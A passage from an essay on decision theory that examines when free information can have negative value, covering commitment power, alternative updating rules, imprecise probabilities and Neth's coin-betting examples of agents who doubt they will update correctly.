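0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 80%

of rainy days, exactly like someone who always follows the worse forecast. Nobody can turn the worse forecast into the better one in this way. Ye counts one source as more informative than another if adding random noise to it can reproduce the other, but not the reverse.

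This is strong general support for the claim that free information won't make an agent with enough commitment power worse off, at least when nobody else is reacting to it. Yet Ye calls the agent's way of updating the "culprit" in the clock case, and mentions a rule by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow that would prevent the loss without any device. Under this rule, the agent conditionalizes on the fact that it is updating on a given piece of evidence, not on the evidence itself. If it updates on "51, 52 or 53" only when the hand is at 52, it becomes certain of 52 and buys the winning bet. Ahmed and Salow would presumably object that a glance can't justify such certainty. But the rule can help without making the agent certain. In Ye's version, where the agent correctly identifies its evidence only 80% of the time, the rule makes it 80% confident of the central position in what it takes its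 evidence to be. When it misidentifies its evidence, that position is next to the true one, and it buys the losing bet. It therefore wins 80% of the time and can expect $0.20, the same as from the policy of buying the opposite bet.

The loss at the clock disappears if the agent can commit, if it updates differently, or if someone paints numbers on the dial. So even if commitment would prevent a loss, a lack of commitment may not have caused it. Someone could still call missing commitment power one cause among several, but in that sense it is also a cause of almost every bad decision. For example, a traveller who misses her train because she misread the timetable would have caught it if she had committed to leaving an hour earlier.

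The cases differ in whether the earlier self expects the later one to be mistaken. In the trust game, A agrees beforehand that if the state is 1 and B has entered, grabbing will bring her 6. Her later beliefs will be accurate, but B foresees how she will act on them. The same is true of Parfit's hitchhiker, who knows in the desert that paying in town will cost him $1,000 and bring him nothing more. The agent at the clock, by contrast, expects its later self to be wrong about which bet will win. Commitment gives A and the hitchhiker something that accurate beliefs can't, while at the clock it stops the agent from acting on inaccurate beliefs.

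*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) considers agents that judge each policy by its lowest expected value. For them, free information can have negative value if they are forced to act on it, but not if they can also choose policies that ignore it. The paper adds that analysts who decide which research to fund are always free not to act on inconclusive evidence.

But an agent can be free to follow such a policy and still not follow it. In Bradley and Steele's urn example, the agent can still bet on black after the news, but under its own rule it now rejects the bet. We could therefore attribute the loss to the rule, or to the news making a precise probability imprecise, rather than to a lack of commitment.

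### An agent that doubts how it will update

The agent at the clock knows that a glance will mislead it, but Neth shows that an agent can have reason to refuse free information even when it only suspects that it might respond badly, and in fact never would.

In one of Neth's examples, Ann can bet on the second of two tosses of a fair coin. A bet on either side wins $1 or loses $2, so its expected value is −$0.50 and she prefers not to bet. She can first look at the result of the first toss, but it is irrelevant to the second, so looking can't improve her decision. Ann also thinks there is a small probability x that, if she looks, she will commit the gambler's fallacy and become 90% confident that the second toss will come out the other way. She would then make a bet that she now values at −$0.50, so the expected value of looking is −x/2 dollars.

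Information that is relevant can have the same effect. Suppose the coin may be biased, so that after one head Ann should give a second head a probability of 2/3, and likewise for tails. She can make a mild bet that wins or loses $1, or a wild one that wins $2 or loses $10. Without information, she can't do better than $0. If she updates correctly after the first toss, she will make the mild bet on the same side, which is worth 2/3 × $1 − 1/3 × $1 = $1/3. But there is a probability x that she will overreact and become 95% confident. (Neth uses 90%, at which the two bets are equally attractive.) She will then make the wild bet, which by her present beliefs is worth 2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $10 = −$2. Looking is therefore worth

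(1 − x) × 1/3 − 2x = 1/3 − 7x/3

dollars, and she should refuse if x is above 1/7.

Below that threshold, she should still look. But Neth proves that if an agent gives any positive probability to not conditionalizing, there is some set of bets for which free information has negative value. The proof assumes that the agent's errors are not systematically related to which act is best. This excludes, for example, a clairvoyant who might profit by becoming confident of the truth instead of conditionalizing. Under the same assumption, doubts about how one will update can never make information more valuable.

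Neth thinks a rational agent should have some doubt about whether she will conditionalize in the future. Whether she will is a question of fact, and a stroke or a drug could prevent it. Psychologists have also found that people often fail to conditionalize. An agent who gave such failures zero probability could never come to suspect them by conditionalizing, whatever she learned. An agent can consistently plan to update correctly while allowing that she might fail, just as someone can plan to run ten kilometres without being certain of finishing.

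Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld suggested that a decision theory might have to rule out paying to avoid free data, and the only theory they knew that did so was Bayesian decision theory with a single prior of a standard kind. Critics of Allais's preferences have used a similar argument. If Neth is right, people who maximize expected utility with precise probabilities should sometimes avoid free information too, so avoiding it is a much weaker objection to other decision theories.

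Neth suggests that the same doubts explain some ordinary behaviour. A patient may decline a blood test because she expects to read too much into a small change within the normal range. An investor may avoid checking his shares every day for fear of trading on random movements. A teacher may grade without seeing names to avoid giving too much weight to a student's earlier marks. Neth doesn't claim to have ruled out other motives in these cases, such as fear of bad news.

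Ann's loss, like the one at the clock, disappears if she can commit. In the first example, she could bind herself not to bet. In the second, she could bind herself to make the mild bet on whichever side came up first. She would then expect $1/3 however likely she was to overreact, whereas refusing to look gets her nothing. But the information is dangerous because she doubts her own reasoning, and if she were sure of updating correctly, she would need no commitment.

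Being updateless would help Ann only if she trusted herself to follow a policy more than she trusts herself to update. That trust may be reasonable, since the policy is simple and she could settle on it before the first toss. But someone who might misjudge a coin after one toss might also abandon her policy once she felt 95% sure of winning. If she thinks that likely enough, she should prefer a machine that reads the first toss and places the mild bet for her.
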